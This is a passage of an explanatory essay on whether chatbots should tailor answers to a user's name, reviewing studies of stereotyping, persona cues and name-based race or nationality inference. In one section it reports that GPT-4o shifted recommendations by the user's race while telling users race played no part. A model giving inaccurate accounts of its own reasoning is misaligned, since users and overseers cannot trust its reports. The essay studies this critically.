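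Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that cultures cross borders and that a country can contain several. They used countries because they had no comparable data on smaller groups. A better defence is that a test can use a model's own categories to reveal its errors. If a model labels a Canadian named James as American, we can show that it is wrong by asking him, without assuming that all Canadians are alike. Without country categories, it would also be impossible to show that models overlook Canada or Peru.

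This defence works for direct guesses of nationality but not for a score that depends on recognising typical dishes, so the objection weakens the results on advice more than those on nationality. The name Yu is a problem for both, because each measure is designed for one country per answer.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of this research should aim for localisation, which means adapting a product to a stated audience. Country is the relevant category for a thermometer reading, a price or the date of Thanksgiving, so testing these by country would not flatten anyone's identity. For a health chatbot, they argue, how much medical language a user understands may matter more than nationality. Localisation still leaves people out. A website that offers a version in "Spanish", they note, rarely lets users choose which country's Spanish they get. Juan would have the same complaint about that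 website as about a chatbot, but its developers would at least have had to decide whom the Spanish version was for.

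## Whether and how a model should use a name

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (*Stereotype or Personalization?*, 2024) tested whether chatbots tailor advice to a user's race, and whether they do so only when the user seems to want it. They generated about 120,000 requests for advice on which American university to attend or which neighbourhood to live in, and sent them to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some requests contained no sign of the user's race. Some stated it, with phrases like "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, through dialect or by mentioning something people associate with a group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

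None of the hints were names, but the same question applies to names, because people rarely give their name to change the advice they get.

For each answer, the researchers calculated the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended universities or neighbourhoods. Stating a race changed the recommendations considerably, except for White users, who got much the same results as users who didn't mention race. Hints had a smaller effect, which was consistently significant for things associated with a race but only sometimes for dialect. The models had generated the lists of associations, which the researchers then trimmed, so the hints were ones the models already connected with a race. An ordinary user's hints might have less effect.

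The researchers also asked the models, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When a request only hinted at race, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. The table shows the average share of residents of the user's own race in the neighbourhoods that GPT-4o recommended:

| User's race | No sign of race in the request | Sign of race, model answered "no" | Sign of race, model answered "yes" |
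|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.2% | 39.3% | – |
| Black | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Hispanic | 35.2% | 38.3% | 49.0% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 11.9% | 18.5% |

GPT-4o's recommendations for Black, Hispanic and Asian users shifted towards their race even when it answered that race had played no part. Some of those answers must have been false, but the shift was small, so many may have been true. A model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not match the calculation that produced the answer. If Maria asks a chatbot whether her name affected its dinner ideas, she can't rely on the reply.

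### The arguments for and against tailoring

An answer that ignores a user's background still suits some people better than others. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that the model then gives good service only to users who match its default assumptions. When requests gave no sign of race, the neighbourhoods that GPT-4o recommended in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were on average 39% White and 12% Black, while the three cities are roughly 30% White and 20% Black. A Black user who wants to live among other Black people has to say so, while a White user with a similar wish is more likely to get suitable suggestions without mentioning it.

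Miao and colleagues make a more limited case for adapting units of measurement, which is fairly safe because units are standard within a country. For example, giving a French user a temperature in Celsius implies nothing about what French people are like.

However, Kantharuban and colleagues point out that giving people different answers to the same question because of their race is close to discrimination. They consider it especially dangerous in housing, because American cities have a history of denying minorities homes outside certain areas. A model can also be wrong about a user's background, since anyone may enjoy Japanese films. Miao and colleagues warn that too much tailoring can overlook people with two cultures, reinforce echo chambers and override what a user asked for.

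Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that a model should tailor its answer only if the user wants it to, use neutral assumptions otherwise, and disclose what it has taken into account. But their results show that neutral assumptions are hard to find, since the models' default recommendations suited White users best.

The reason someone mentions a detail is often the best evidence of what they want. A user who writes "I'm Mexican, what should I cook?" probably wants the answer to reflect that, whereas a user who signs an email "Maria" has given her name only to sign the email. Even if Maria would like food from home, her name doesn't establish which country that is. A model therefore has much less reason to tailor its answer to a shared name than to a stated nationality.

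### How much a name changes an answer

In two large studies from 2026, names had little effect compared with other persona cues. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six cues. Four gave the model either a name or a direct statement of the user's group, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, one set written by real people and the other by language models. The cues represented ten personas, each defined by an age group, a gender or a race. The researchers put 1,666 questions to seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and collected more than 10.5 million responses.

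The questions covered eight tasks, such as medical advice, salary advice and judging who was at fault in a quarrel. For each task, the researchers compared the answers across ages, genders and races, which made 24 comparisons per cue. Direct statements in the user's message led to significant differences in 20 of the 24, real conversations in 9, and names in the system prompt in only one. Even if names had no effect, there was roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one significant result at the researchers' 1% threshold. In the salary task, the models recommended up to $5,000 more for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age.

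Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for medical, legal and salary advice, presented the user's name as a stored memory, and measured how much adding the name changed the answer to each question. Typically Black names and typically White names changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99 between the two sets of changes.

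The models may often have failed to connect the names with a race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, with "unknown" as an option, it answered "Black" for between 8.6% and 35.6% of the prompts with typically Black names, depending on the list of names. It did so for 99.3% of the prompts that stated the race. The inferred race was associated with a difference of about $1,200 in GPT-5.2's salary recommendations. Once the researchers controlled for the inferred race, the race that the prompt was meant to signal made no significant difference.

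These results don't necessarily conflict with the strong effect of Japanese names in the tests by Pawar and colleagues. Both 2026 studies looked at groups within the United States, not at countries, and Takashi is a much clearer sign of Japan than most American first names are of a race. The questions also differed. Whether someone should see a doctor about sudden weight loss has much the same answer for everyone, while a dinner suggestion has to come from some cuisine.

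The topic of a conversation can matter more to a model's advice than who the user is. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, added advice questions to the end of real conversations by people who had reported their age, gender, religion and other details. The average recommended salary differed by at most $571 between any two groups, while recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Part of this difference is expected, because averages vary less than individual cases. But the topic, such as travel or looking for a job, predicted the advice better than the user's group did.

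### Studies that rely on names alone

A researcher who uses only one kind of cue may reach a conclusion that another cue would reverse. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine combinations of model and task, and in eight of them at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. Using names seldom led to the opposite conclusion from the majority of cues, but it usually showed almost no difference between the groups.

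A study that uses names to represent nationalities could therefore make a model look fairer than it is. This fits the results of Pelosio and colleagues, who found less bias after replacing nationalities with names. A low bias score for Hussein's family doesn't show that the model would be fair to a family described as Iraqi.

The problem is less serious for Pawar and colleagues, because they were studying how models respond to names. Their baseline of prompts without a name is more doubtful, because adding a name can change a model's answers whatever group the name suggests. This might be why some models gave fewer Canadian suggestions to people with Canadian names than to anonymous users. Prompts with a meaningless username would be a better baseline, because they would show how much of the change comes from the particular name.

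Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the results for each one separately, and checking how often the model infers the intended group. For a Canadian called James, a researcher could compare three conversations: one with only his name, one in which he mentions a shop in Halifax, and one in which he says he is Canadian. If the advice became more Canadian only in the last two, the model could adapt to a Canadian, but the name alone would not prompt it to. If the advice stayed the same in all three, the name would not be the problem.

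### What a profile costs the individual

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing which groups a person belongs to helps a model predict what that person thinks. They took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and had seven models predict their answers to 55 questions. The models received either no information, a profile, or a conversation about careers or investments that a language model had written to fit the person. The profiles listed details such as age, education, occupation and continent, but no names.

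The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the predicted and actual answers. They also compared both sets of answers with the group's median answer to each question. If the prediction was closer to these medians than the person's own answers were, they counted the person as pulled towards the group. When they used another group member's answers as the prediction, this happened about 50% of the time.

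| Model | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Correlation, conversation | Pulled towards the group, profile | Pulled towards the group, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

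Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, but GPT-5.1's accuracy rose by only 0.03, while its predictions for four out of five people moved towards their group. A smaller Qwen model became less accurate, and its predictions for 69.4% of people moved towards their group.

What Zhong and colleagues call stereotyping is much the same as what a careful statistician would do. If we know only a person's group, the guess with the smallest expected error is close to the group's average, and that guess is nearer the centre than most members are. We'd therefore expect a high figure from any good guess based on a profile. It becomes a problem when a chatbot treats the guess as the person's own view.

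A low figure also doesn't show that a model predicts an individual's answers well. When given a conversation instead of a profile, GPT-5.1 pulled only 32.4% of people towards their group, but its predictions were less accurate than with no information. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest figures in the table, and the researchers attribute its behaviour to random noise. The conversations may have made GPT-5.1's answers more varied without making them more like the user's.

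The researchers also tested four models with 80 conversations by real people, and three of them gave answers further from the group's centre than they did with a profile. They suggest that chatbots with memory should store what a user has said and done instead of demographic labels. The same approach would make sense for names. "Maria cooked a fish stew on Sunday" is more useful for planning dinner than "Maria, probably Mexican", and it doesn't depend on a guess about her country.

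### A dinner suggestion for Maria

Maria asks a chatbot what to make for dinner, and it has no information about her except her name. It could ignore the name, ask her a question, offer dishes from several countries, or choose one country and tell her it did so.

Maria loses little if the model ignores her name, because the name was weak evidence of her country. A user called Takashi might lose a bit more, because his name is stronger evidence. Without the name, the reply would still reflect the model's defaults, which also lean towards some countries. A developer also has to make sure that the model ignores the name, and one way is to instruct it to. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which describes a method for giving models cultural knowledge, includes the instruction "Do not infer cultural identities from names or language." Adding an instruction like this takes almost no effort, but a developer would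 need to compare replies with and without names to find out whether it works.

Removing the name is more certain. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, tested this on embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. In one story, Alejandro finds an injured bird and feeds it. In a second, Jelani does the same. In a third, Alejandro hunts the bird and eats it. 13 of the 14 models rated the two stories about Alejandro as more alike than the two about feeding the bird. When the researchers removed names from texts before processing them, the models did better on two practical tasks.

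They didn't test chatbot replies, where a missing name can cause trouble. An email needs a signature, though a program could replace the name with a placeholder and restore it afterwards. A Spanish letter about Maria also needs feminine adjectives, and a placeholder would hide the best clue to her gender. Removing the name from a dinner request would do no harm.

Asking gives the chatbot better information, but Maria has to send an extra message. A question about what she likes or has in the fridge would be more helpful and less intrusive than one about her country, since she may be Portuguese and cook Thai food most nights. Many people would still rather get some ideas straight away. Asking makes more sense when the answer depends on the country and a mistake would matter, such as when James wants to know the date of Thanksgiving.

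The third option follows from a formula that Miao and colleagues give for how a model should ideally respond:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, background) × P

The model works out which answers would suit each possible background, weights them by how likely that background is, and adds up the results. For a list of dinner ideas, this means including dishes from several countries. Take the invented name again, with 50% of its bearers in country A, 33% in B and 17% in C, and suppose that each of them wants a dish from their own country:

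| Three dinner ideas | Suitable ideas per person, on average | People with at least one suitable idea |
|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.5 | 50% |
| Two from A and one from B | 1.3 | 83% |
| One from each country | 1.0 | 100% |

The list from A alone has the highest average, but half of the people get nothing they want. Since most people cook only one dinner a night, the last column matters more. Real users prefer their own country's food less strongly than this example assumes, which makes a varied list even safer. However, most of the ideas on a varied list won't suit any given user. Offering variety also fails when the user needs a single answer, although a chatbot can easily give a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

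Finally, the chatbot could write, "I've assumed you'd like something Mexican. Tell me if that's wrong." This lets Maria correct the assumption and comes closest to the openness that Kantharuban and colleagues want. But she may find being taken for Mexican more annoying than skipping a taco recipe. Stating the assumption first could also make the reply more one-sided. Miao and colleagues found that models adapted their units much more consistently after working out the user's country. In the same way, a model that first inferred Maria was from Mexico could suggest only Mexican food.

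Nobody appears to have tested with users whether a model handles shared names best by asking where the person is from, offering dishes from several countries, or stating its assumption. When someone named Maria wants dinner ideas, a varied list seems best because it is useful whichever country she is from, doesn't require a guess, and is close to what a sensible person would suggest to a stranger.

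### When someone needs a country for every name

A chatbot can help Maria without deciding where she is from, but some researchers and institutions want a nationality or ethnic group for every name on a list. They could ask the model for probabilities instead of a single label.

Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *lBISG*, show how single labels distort comparisons between two groups. If the outcome doesn't depend on people's names once their group and location are known, then within each location:

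measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the shares of people under each label who belong to the other group. Suppose 70% of Americans and 50% of Canadians are satisfied with a chatbot, a gap of 20 percentage points. If 10% of the people labelled American are Canadian and 30% of those labelled Canadian are American, the measured gap is 12 points. If a classifier labels every James as American, a researcher who studies people called James can't measure a gap.

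Probabilities give more accurate totals than single labels, as they did for Y. Wang. Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial make-up of Florida's voters with a standard method that uses surnames and addresses. Giving each voter the most likely label overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4.

When researchers compare groups, how they use the probabilities matters as much as having them. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) used a sample of North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The true gap between Black and White voters in registering as Democrats was 52.9 percentage points. Assigning each voter a single label understated this gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and weighting voters by their probabilities understated it by 58% to 81%. A statistical method that estimates race and party together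 came within about one percentage point of the true gap.

Language models can supply such probabilities, though not always good ones. Chasalow and colleagues asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b how likely people with each surname were to belong to each American racial group or Lebanese religious sect, and combined its answers with data on where people lived. They compared this with their own method, which uses a language model only to list typical names for each group. In Florida, the direct probabilities were better at ranking Asian voters above others, scoring 0.43 compared with 0.26. But they led to larger errors in the estimated share of Black voters registered as Democrats, at 7.5 percentage points compared with 4.4. The researchers did not test countries or compare the probabilities with single labels from the same model.

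A model may rank people well and still give the wrong percentages, so anyone who uses its probabilities should check them against known cases. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) also reports that, among commercial models, only OpenAI's return the probabilities behind their answers. With other companies' models, a researcher has to ask the model to state percentages in its reply.

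A model can also leave a name unlabelled. In the tests by Pipal and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for only half of the North Carolina voters and was correct for 89.3% of those. A conventional classifier was correct for 90.0% of the same voters, so Haiku had mostly labelled the easy names.

A model that declines to guess does no harm to a chatbot user, but it can skew a researcher's data just as dropping ambiguous names does. Haiku left older Black voters unlabeled especially often, and the age gap between White and Black voters appeared to be about 10 years when it was 4.3. Filling in the missing labels with another tool removed only part of this error, because the rest came from wrong labels.
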